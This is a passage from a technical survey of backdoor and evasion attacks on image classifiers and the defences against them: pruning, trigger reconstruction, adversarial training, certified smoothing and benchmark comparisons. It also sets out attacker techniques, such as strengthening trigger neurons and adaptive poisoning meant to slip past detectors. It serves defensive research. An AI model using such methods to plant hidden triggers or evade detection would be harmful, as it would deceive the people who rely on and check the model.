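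Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the training data are clean, because the same poisoned images would plant it again. It also requires the full training set and enough computing power to train on it, which someone who downloaded a finished network may not have. Most research on removal therefore looks for methods that need less data and computation.

### A US backdoor in a Swedish classifier

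In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether their road-sign backdoor would survive if a user retrained part of the network for a different task. They adapted the backdoored US network to Swedish signs, which were divided into five categories instead of three. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. They did the same with a US network that had no backdoor.

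| Starting network | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3, so some of the backdoor survived, but its effect was much weaker than the original. On US signs, the version that gave random wrong labels had left only 1.3% of triggered images correctly classified.

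The neurons that respond only to the trigger are in the last convolutional layer, which the user kept, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that triggered Swedish signs still activated them. The new final layers were trained only on clean images, which leave those neurons inactive. As with the dark fourth pixel, training therefore produces no gradient for the weights that connect them to the new layers. Those weights probably stay near their random starting values, which would explain why the trigger disturbs the new classifier without producing a label the attacker chose.

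An attacker can increase the disturbance before publishing the network by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons. Multiplying them by 10 lowers clean accuracy only slightly compared with the honest network, but multiplying them by 100 lowers it by more than 13 points, which a user would probably notice.

Later attackers designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for testing backdoors, lists two such attacks among its twelve. One of them, the latent backdoor, gives a triggered image the same internal representation as an image of the target class. If the user's new final layer learns to recognise that class, it also assigns triggered images to it. In the paper's tests, attacks with lower success rates tended to transfer to new tasks better than those with higher rates.

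### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning can also be a deliberate defence. The defender briefly continues training the suspect network on a small set of clean images, hoping the weights will move away from the backdoor. The BackdoorBench experiments used 5% of the training set for this.

Fine-tuning on clean images would not remove the backdoor from the four-pixel classifier, because those images never light the fourth pixel and w₄ stays at −3 however long the training lasts. In a deep network, clean images usually activate some of the neurons that the backdoor uses, so fine-tuning can change those neurons' weights. How much the weights change depends on how many mistakes the network makes on the clean images.

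This may explain a surprising result from Wu and colleagues. As they increased the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 10%, the attack success rate after fine-tuning first rose and then fell sharply. In a clean-label attack they examined more closely, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning, so there was little error to correct and the neurons' activity changed little. At 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more and weakened the backdoor. An attacker who poisons more images can therefore end up with a backdoor that is easier to remove.

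Pruning targets the neurons that fine-tuning cannot change. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) runs the suspect network on clean validation images and records the average activity of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. It then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, 4% in the paper's experiments. In the four-pixel classifier, this would delete the fourth pixel first.

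Deleting neurons has roughly three phases. The first deletions have no effect because they remove neurons that no input activates. The next remove neurons that only the trigger activates, so the backdoor fails while clean accuracy holds. The last remove neurons that clean images need. In the experiments, the backdoor failed only after the defender had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't tell when the backdoor has failed and have to keep deleting until clean accuracy falls.

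Liu and colleagues pruned three backdoored networks, which reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the backdoor and ordinary recognition depend on the same neurons, and deleting them would ruin the classifier. But clean images activate these neurons, so fine-tuning can change their weights. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned the network first and fine-tuned it afterwards. In the best case, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%. But Wang, Yao and colleagues found in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that the combined method quickly lowered the performance of one of their traffic-sign classifiers.

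### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger itself. It assumes that the defender has the weights and some correctly labelled clean images, and it works in four steps:

1. Choose a label t and suppose that it is the attacker's target class.
2. Search for one pattern Δ and one mask m that turn clean images into class t. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original. The altered image is x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ, and the search minimises L(F_θ(x'), t) + λ|m|. Here |m| is the sum of the mask values. The program adjusts λ to keep the mask small while more than 99% of the images still change to t.
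3. Repeat the search for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per label.
4. Compare the sizes of the masks and flag any label whose mask is unusually small.

The comparison in step 4 uses the median mask size and the median distance from it (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). A label's anomaly index is

|mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and the program flags a label with a small mask if its index is above 2. The search in step 2 amounts to a universal evasion attack, and a backdoor makes that attack unusually cheap for one label. On the honest four-pixel classifier, a mask that moves every class A image into class B needs a total size of just over 1. On the poisoned classifier, just over 0.67 on the fourth pixel is enough.

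Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. The test also flagged some uninfected labels, including 23 in a face-recognition network with 1,283 people. For the four networks with BadNets triggers, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original. For the two with triggers from TrojanNN, which designs its trigger around chosen neurons, it appeared elsewhere and was 6 to 11 times smaller, so the pattern the search finds can activate the backdoor but differ from the attacker's.

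The search took 14.6 seconds per label for the 1,283-person network, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Stopping early and examining only the most suspicious labels in full reduced this to 1.3 hours. A full analysis of the most complex networks could take 17 days.

With a reconstructed trigger, a defender can block inputs that activate the same neurons, delete those neurons, or make the network "unlearn" the trigger. Unlearning means fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carry the reconstructed trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include. The poisoned four-pixel classifier gives a class A image with the fourth pixel lit a probability of only 0.09 of being class A, so training on that image with the correct label pushes w₄ up with a force of 0.91. But Pang, Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning a backdoor could create new vulnerabilities, and other patterns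 that activate the original backdoor may remain.

The method relies on the trigger being a small pattern that covers part of the image and works on images of every class, and on most labels being free of backdoors. A warp moves existing pixels instead of pasting a pattern over them, so the formula in step 2 cannot describe it.

### What large benchmarks found

Most papers that propose a defence test it on a few attacks of the researchers' choosing. BackdoorBench compared 12 attacks and 16 defences under the same conditions. It covered five poisoning rates, four datasets and four network architectures, for a total of 11,492 attack-defence pairs.

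Most defences removed the BadNets patch easily, but Blended, the faint overlay that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017, resisted most of them on all four datasets. A defence's success against BadNets alone is therefore weak evidence that it works against other attacks. The defences were also much less effective on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model classified triggered images correctly after the defence. This is a stricter test than attack success rate, since a stop sign that is no longer classified as a speed limit sign may still be misclassified as a warning sign. Models recovered the correct label less often on datasets with more classes.

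Higher poisoning rates helped some defences and hurt others. ABL, a defence that sets aside training images the network learns unusually fast, set aside 500 images in a test on CIFAR-10. None of the 500 was poisoned when 5% of the training set was poisoned, but all of them were when the rate was 10%. Several other filtering methods missed more poisoned images at higher poisoning rates and left a stronger backdoor.

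Abad and colleagues used harder data. About 73% of the defence papers they reviewed relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They tested 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet, using four architectures. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time. The table gives averages for four of the defences on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoning | Attack success, 20% poisoning | Clean accuracy, no attack |
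|---|---|---|---|
| NAD (a form of fine-tuning) | 32.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| I-BAU (unlearning of adversarial examples) | 24.6% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Spectral Signatures (removal of unusual training images) | 41.4% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| Metasift (search for a clean subset of the data) | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% |

The last column shows how the defences affect a classifier that never had a backdoor. I-BAU and Metasift severely damaged such classifiers, so a customer who applies one of these defences as a precaution could suffer more harm than an attack would have caused.

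The ranking changed on ImageNet, where Metasift was the only defence that worked. Its clean accuracy was roughly 66% to 80%, and the attack success rate was at most 1% on all four architectures. The other defences left the backdoor in place, ruined the classifier, or did not finish within the time limit. It is unclear why Metasift, which keeps only 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, should be the only one to succeed on a larger dataset. Part of the reason may be that Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they concede probably underestimates several of them. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better settings.

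Across ten repetitions of one experiment, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good result may be luck.

### Vision transformers and attackers who know the defence

Researchers developed most of these defences on convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% on a convolutional network but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. Transformers were not always harder to defend, as Metasift worked well with them on ImageNet.

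*DF-LoGiT* (2026) presents a backdoor for vision transformers, with a trigger in three parts. Neural Cleanse did not find the true target class, and its reconstructed trigger succeeded on only 0.03% of images. Its search kept producing masks that covered the whole image. Limiting the masks to 2% of the image's area did not help, probably because the backdoor responds to a combination of separate parts. Even after fine-pruning removed neurons from all 12 blocks of the network, the attack still succeeded on an average of 92.51% of images with two parts of the trigger and on all images with three.

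Those defences are old, and the attack was designed to defeat them. Newer methods can do better on ordinary backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests an improved form of adversarial unlearning on a transformer from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The researchers planted backdoors by fine-tuning the transformer on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The better of two versions of their defence reduced the average attack success rate to 5.08% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.70 percentage points. That loss is large for CIFAR-10, where a vision transformer normally classifies about 97% of images correctly.

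An adaptive attack is a harder test, and only about 58% of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues had faced one. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, describe three ways to prepare poisoned data that make triggered images harder to separate from clean ones:

- "Laundry" adds images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the four-pixel classifier, such a copy initially pushes w₄ up half as hard as a mislabelled copy pushes it down. The result is a weaker and less conspicuous reaction to the trigger.
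- "Slow release" uses only part of the trigger in training, such as two patches out of four, and the whole trigger in the attack.
- "Target mapping" makes the same trigger lead to different labels, depending for example on the image's original class.

An attacker can combine all three methods without controlling the training program. Many detectors look for the unusual activity that triggered images cause inside the network, and these methods remove much of the difference between triggered and clean images. Mo and colleagues therefore had to revise their earlier detector, TED, which records how closely an image's activity at each layer resembles that of its predicted class. The new version gives more weight to the layers that best separate clean and triggered images. Under every adaptive attack they tried, more than 90% of the images it flagged carried a trigger.

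Pang, Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the defences on their platform failed against adaptive attacks. Different kinds of defence, such as inspecting the model and filtering its inputs, were considerably harder to defeat when combined.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes TRIM, a program for users who can only send images to a classifier and read its answers, and so cannot fine-tune or inspect it. TRIM divides an incoming image into regions, paints over one region at a time with plausible content and sends each version to the classifier. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. It then paints over all the suspicious regions together and uses the resulting label. In the best case this reduced attack success to 1.16%, and the highest clean accuracy was 87.87%. TRIM skips large regions, because painting over the main object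 would also change the label. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the user has to check every image for as long as the classifier is in use.

### Why evasion survives retraining

Evasion needs no planted weakness, so removing something from the weights cannot stop it. An adversarial example often works even on a network the attacker has never seen. Suppose someone trains a second four-pixel classifier on other images of the same two classes and gets weights of (1.6, −1.2, 0.7, 0) and a bias of −0.4. This classifier gives the original example image a score of 0.60. It gives the FGSM image computed for the first classifier, (0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0), a score of −0.275, so it also labels that image class B.

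This works because both classifiers learned from the same regularities. The first pixel is brighter in class A and the second is brighter in class B, so the two classifiers' weights have the same signs but different sizes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives essentially this explanation for real networks. The fourth pixel carries no information in clean data, so a trigger there has no effect on any classifier trained only on clean data.

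Adversarial examples transfer less reliably between real networks, as shown by the sign attacks that failed on commercial cars. Retraining from scratch may therefore stop some of an attacker's existing stickers from working, but an attacker who can query the new classifier or obtain its weights can compute new ones.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence against evasion changes what the network learns. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, replaces the usual training problem with

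min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(F_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ to image x_i, within the budget ε, that raises the loss the most. In the outer part, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each image in a batch, then updates the weights using the altered images with their correct labels. It repeats this throughout training because every update to the weights changes which perturbations are the worst.

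Adversarial training with 7-step PGD takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each update needs seven gradients for the pixels and one for the weights. Using FGSM instead would reduce the factor to two, but training with FGSM at a large perturbation budget gives no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, and a linear classifier illustrates one reason. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.15 brighter in class A than in class B, and ε is 0.1. An attacker can darken it by 0.1 in class A images and brighten it by 0.1 in class B images, which reverses the difference. Any weight on that pixel now helps the attacker more than the defender, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. The classifier then loses information that was useful for clean images.

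The RobustBench leaderboard lists the best results so far under AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each of the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset and budget.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network | Average clean-accuracy loss, all robust models |
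|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean size 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, which is a fairer measure of the loss from adversarial training than the gap to the best ordinary network. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. This affects the average loss on CIFAR-100, which is only 13.96 points for the exact matches.

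The CIFAR-10 record is about 31 points above the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for the original model from Mądry and colleagues. An attacker still succeeds on about 20% of the CIFAR-10 images that the best model otherwise classifies correctly, and on about 21% for ImageNet. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed, since its newest model dates from 2024, although researchers may have published stronger ones elsewhere.

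These figures apply only to the stated budgets. Training against small changes across the whole image does not guarantee protection against large changes in one place, such as a sticker.

### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no change within a given size can alter the label of a particular image, so the result holds for any attack that stays within that size. For a linear classifier, the FGSM arithmetic already provides such a proof, showing that no change smaller than 0.2 per pixel can change the label of the four-pixel example.

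Deep networks need other methods. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change with a Euclidean size below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed size is about 0.58, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is fewer than 3 steps out of 255 per value. The defender also has to classify a large number of noisy copies to estimate p, and more noise gives a larger guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise.

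The guarantee depends only on how the finished classifier behaves, so it also covers a backdoor trigger that is small enough. Pang, Zhang and colleagues include randomised smoothing among their backdoor defences. But even a one-pixel trigger can be too large for the guarantee to cover. Turning one colour pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.73, three times the guaranteed size in the example, and they found that one-pixel triggers often had success rates above 95%.

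### What each defence needs

A defender's choice of defence depends largely on the resources they have. Nearly 60% of the backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed apply to a finished model, and 33% apply during training. The table lists the main requirements of the methods in this section.

| Defence | Clean data | Access | Assumed form of the trigger or perturbation | Attack it addresses |
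|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | A complete clean training set | Control of training | None | Backdoor |
| Filtering the training data | Often a small clean set | The poisoned dataset | Poisoned images differ measurably from clean ones | Backdoor |
| Fine-tuning | A small clean set | Weights | None, but the backdoor must share neurons with ordinary recognition | Backdoor |
| Pruning | A clean validation set | Weights | The trigger uses neurons that clean images leave inactive | Backdoor |
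| Trigger reconstruction | Labelled clean images | Weights | A small fixed pattern that works on most images | Backdoor |
| Painting over regions (TRIM) | None | Queries only | The trigger lies in regions that are not too large | Backdoor |
| Adversarial training | A correctly labelled training set | Control of training | A stated norm and budget | Evasion |
| Randomised smoothing | None at test time; usually training images with added noise | Many queries per image | A limit on the Euclidean size of the change | Evasion, and very small triggers |

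## Experiments on whether training against evasion stops backdoors

Experiments published between 2020 and 2022 gave conflicting results on whether adversarial training also stops backdoors. A defender who trains against PGD might hope for some protection, because a backdoor trigger is a change to the input and adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when the input changes. In one experiment, adversarial training made backdoors much more successful. In another it stopped them almost completely, and in a third the outcome depended on the kind of perturbation used in training.

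### Small patches with correct labels

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained two networks with the same architecture on the same poisoned training set, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their trigger was a small patch in the bottom-right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They added it to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged. This is the simple clean-label attack that had worked poorly for Turner and colleagues.

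| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is half of the target class. An ImageNet class is only about 0.1% of the training set, so 5% could not come from one class. In their reply to the conference's reviewers, Weng and colleagues equate half of an ImageNet class with 0.05% of the training set.

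The increase also appeared with weaker attacks. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, adversarial training raised the backdoor's success from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger at the original poisoning rate, success rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Weng and colleagues report in their supplement that training against FGSM instead of PGD had a smaller effect, raising success on ImageNet only from 3.9% to 18.8%.

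They also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that certifies robustness by calculating how far a network's outputs can move when every pixel varies within the budget. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%.

### Robust features, and doubts about a trade-off

Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features each network relies on. Adversarial training makes faint regularities useless, so the network depends more on robust features, such as large shapes, which a small perturbation cannot reverse. A patch that always appears with the same label is also a robust feature. As evidence, they map the pixels that most affect each network's output on an ImageNet picture. The adversarially trained network's map follows visible shapes more closely.

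The attack by Turner and colleagues suggests a second reason. They used PGD to make correctly labelled poisoned images harder to recognise, so that the network would learn the trigger. Adversarial training has the same effect, because the defender runs PGD on every image in every round.

Weng and colleagues tested a trigger that removes the blue from a small region. They regard it as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. This result can still fit the explanation, because setting a colour value to zero can change it by far more than 8/255. The trigger is therefore not small by the measure that PGD uses, even though it is hard for people to see.

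Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2020, questioned both its explanation and the word "trade-off". One found the explanation too weak because it rested on an example image. Another considered it unrealistic to poison half of a class, but accepted that the results at lower poisoning rates supported the same conclusion. The meta-reviewer suggested a narrower description, that robust networks more readily pick up triggers that agree with the image's class.

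Several of the paper's results favour the narrower description. Weng and colleagues told the reviewers that when the poisoned images have wrong labels, the backdoor succeeds about equally often under ordinary and adversarial training. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on large input gradients. A weak penalty raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points but the backdoor's success rate from 45.3% to 80.2%. On MNIST, combining adversarial training with layers that remove noise gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% and a backdoor success rate of 20.8%, only slightly above the 17.2% for ordinary training. So either robustness or vulnerability to backdoors can increase a lot with little change in the other.

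### Finding and removing the backdoor

Weng and colleagues then tested defences on the poisoned data and on the finished networks. For the data, they used two methods that detect poisoned images by the unusual activity they cause inside a network, and they told the defender which class was the target. When 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned, 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images removed by one of these methods, Spectral Signatures, were poisoned, compared with 50%, 10% and 5% of all images in the target class. The defender would have done about as well by removing images from that class at random.

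Removing the backdoor after training worked much better on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the network to ignore it, reduced the success of a complicated watermark trigger from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary one. The ImageNet results were similar, with success falling from 49.7% to 4.0% on the adversarially trained network and from 96.3% to 39.8% on the ordinary one. The pattern reconstructed from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real trigger.

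These comparisons vary both the training method and the labels. The adversarially trained networks learned from correctly labelled poisoned images, while the ordinary ones learned from mislabelled images. Some of the difference in detection and removal may therefore come from the labels.

### Training against moved pixels

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the budget and type of perturbation used in training. They first put a clean-label checkerboard patch of 3 by 3 pixels on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. When training limited the change to each pixel, as PGD usually does, the backdoor succeeded more often as the budget rose to 12/255, where it worked on every image and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor almost stopped working, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

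Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly to raise the loss without changing their brightness directly, worked much better. With the smallest budget Gao and colleagues tried, the network had a clean accuracy of about 85% and the backdoor almost never succeeded. They conjecture that the movements distort the patch, so the network cannot rely on its exact form. Training with random movements was much less effective. At about 84% clean accuracy, the patch succeeded on 45.0% of images, compared with 3.0% after spatial adversarial training.

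The faint Blended overlay still succeeded about 80% of the time after spatial training, but ordinary adversarial training with a budget of only 4/255 reduced its success from 98.5% to 4.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. WaNet's warped images lost their effect under every type of adversarial training that Gao and colleagues tried.

The defence combined a per-pixel budget of 2/255 with the small spatial budget, because a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect. The table gives averages over seven attacks, most of which use wrong labels.

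| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.41% | 97.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Composite adversarial | 81.60% | 2.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.89% | 97.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Composite adversarial | 56.18% | 5.46% |

The method needs no clean data, but it lowers clean accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, which is a large loss. On CIFAR-100, one overlay trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The experiments measured only clean accuracy and backdoor success, so they don't show how well the composite networks resist evasion. The per-pixel budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

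Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which searches for poisoned images that would still plant a backdoor during adversarial training. It succeeded at most 2.8% of the time against per-pixel training at 8/255. This is weak evidence of security, because the same attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time against ordinary training, even with its largest budget. They did not test it against the composite method.

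### Spare capacity and a faint X

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. Their theory covers two-class problems in which a perfect classifier exists and the learner picks a classifier that makes no errors on the training set. The attacker adds mislabelled examples to that set, each with a trigger that does not change its true class.

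They define the memorisation capacity of a learning problem using inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data. It is the largest number k of separate sets of such inputs, X₁, …, X_k, such that, whichever label is assigned to each set, some available classifier gives those labels and is still correct on ordinary data with probability 1.

The fourth pixel of the small classifier is an example, because ordinary images never light it. If linear classifiers work in d dimensions and the ordinary data occupy only s of them, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s, which is 4 − 3 = 1 here. If the data fill a solid region of the space, leaving no direction unused, the capacity is zero.

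Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny in a large dataset. A capacity of zero rules out only backdoors that leave the classifier perfect on ordinary data, so an attacker who accepts a few errors might still succeed.

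A second theorem concerns adversarial training when the learner knows the set of permitted triggers and can minimise the worst-case loss over all of them. A poisoned training set might contain a 3 marked with an X and labelled "0". It also contains ordinary 3s with the correct label, and adversarial training requires the classifier to keep labelling these "3" when an X is added. No classifier can give X-marked 3s both labels. With enough data, either the worst-case training loss stays high, so the learner can tell that something is wrong with the data, or it is low and the classifier resists the trigger.

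One experiment tested whether PGD training stops backdoors on MNIST, using a small X in the top left corner of the image as the trigger. The X changed each pixel by at most 0.3, the same limit used in PGD training. The table gives results for target class 0.

| Share of training set poisoned | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Training error under PGD, adversarial training |
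|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% |

With other target digits, the backdoor's success rate after adversarial training never exceeded 6%. The error on clean test digits rose only from 2% to 6%, so the training error was a much clearer warning sign. However, training lasted only two passes over the data, and a longer run might fit more of the poisoned images.

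### What explains the disagreement

Weng et al. and Manoj and Blum got opposite results, although both used MNIST, a small convolutional network and a PGD budget of 0.3. Neither the dataset nor the budget alone can therefore explain the difference. Weng et al. left the labels correct and used a patch that could exceed the budget, while Manoj and Blum used wrong labels and kept the trigger within the budget.

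In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) ran PGD adversarial training on seven kinds of poisoned data, including mislabelled images with patches, correctly labelled images with patches, and mislabelled images with overlays.

| Study and dataset | Labels of poisoned images | Trigger | Training budget | Backdoor success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
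| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | Correct | Patch | 0.3 | 67.2% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST, 5% poisoned | Wrong | X, at most 0.3 per pixel | 0.3 | 0% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, CIFAR-10 | Correct | Patch | 8/255 | 99.97% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | Patch | 8/255 | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | Overlay at 10% opacity | 8/255 | 3.37% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Wrong | Overlay | 4/255 | 4.56% |

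Patches survive per-pixel adversarial training whether the poisoned images are labelled correctly or not, but the faint triggers do not. The size of the trigger relative to the perturbation budget seems to decide whether a backdoor survives. The labels affect how well the backdoor works before adversarial training. A mislabelled patch already succeeds on nearly every image, so its success rate can hardly rise. A correctly labelled patch starts with a low success rate, which adversarial training can raise.

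A one-pixel trigger stays detectable during adversarial training if it is bright enough. Suppose its brightness is t in poisoned images and 0 in clean ones. PGD can change a pixel by at most ε, so it can darken the trigger to t − ε in a poisoned image and brighten the same pixel to ε in a clean one. The two ranges stay separate whenever t is greater than 2ε. If t is 1 and ε is 0.3, the pixel is at least 0.7 in poisoned images and at most 0.3 in clean ones, so a neuron that responds only above 0.5 can still tell them apart. If t and ε are both 0.3, PGD can remove the trigger completely from a poisoned image and add it to a clean one.

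The factor of two also appears in a theorem about a different attack. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who slightly alters the training images, without adding a trigger, so that adversarial training fails to protect against evasion. If the attacker can change each image by ε, training with the usual budget of ε may fail, but a budget of 2ε is always enough because it covers every change of size ε to the original image, wherever the attacker has moved it. In practice, 1.5 to 1.75 times ε worked best. Increasing the budget doesn't work for a black-and-white patch, since a per-pixel budget large enough to cover the patch would allow the training program to erase the whole picture.

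Two other results also conflict, probably because the poisoning rates differed. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found almost no backdoor success, whereas Weng and colleagues found 100%. Both used small clean-label patches, but Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the target class, while Weng and colleagues poisoned 50%. Zhao and Wressnegger likewise found that adversarial training works better against patches when fewer images carry them. The Gao and Weng studies also used different network architectures, which may have contributed to the conflict.

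Network size seems to matter less. When Weng and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of their CIFAR-10 network, the backdoor's success rate after adversarial training fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%. This is consistent with the capacity theorem, which requires only enough spare capacity for one trigger. Both networks probably have far more than that.

More recent theory addresses how strong the trigger has to be once there is room for it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies ordinary training and finds that, if a network's internal features stay fixed, the necessary trigger strength is proportional to 1/√π, where π is the poisoning rate. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned images then needs a trigger ten times as strong. Networks that learn their features, as deep networks normally do, can be backdoored with weaker triggers. An attacker may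 also do better by using a weaker trigger in the training data than in the attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) points out that a strong training trigger makes the poisoned images easy to classify, which can reduce their influence on the weights.

### Separating suspicious data first

Zhao and Wressnegger use the difference between patches and faint triggers as the basis of a defence, A-ABL. It has three stages:

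1. Train a network normally on all the data, for 20 passes in their experiments.
2. Attack every training image with a few small FGSM steps, within a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Set aside the images whose labels are hard to change. An automatic threshold divides the images into two groups by their loss after the attack.
3. Discard the first network and train a new one on the remaining images, using PGD adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

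The second stage removes images poisoned with a patch. A backdoored network connects the patch with the target class so strongly that a small perturbation seldom changes its answer, while most clean images change class easily. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets, poisoned images made up only 0.13% of the data left after this stage. The stage removed almost none of the overlay images, which made up 10.04% of the remaining data, but adversarial training in the third stage suppresses them.

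| Dataset | Backdoor success, adversarial training alone | Backdoor success, A-ABL | Clean accuracy, adversarial training alone | Clean accuracy, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.19% | 3.00% | 83.42% | 82.90% |
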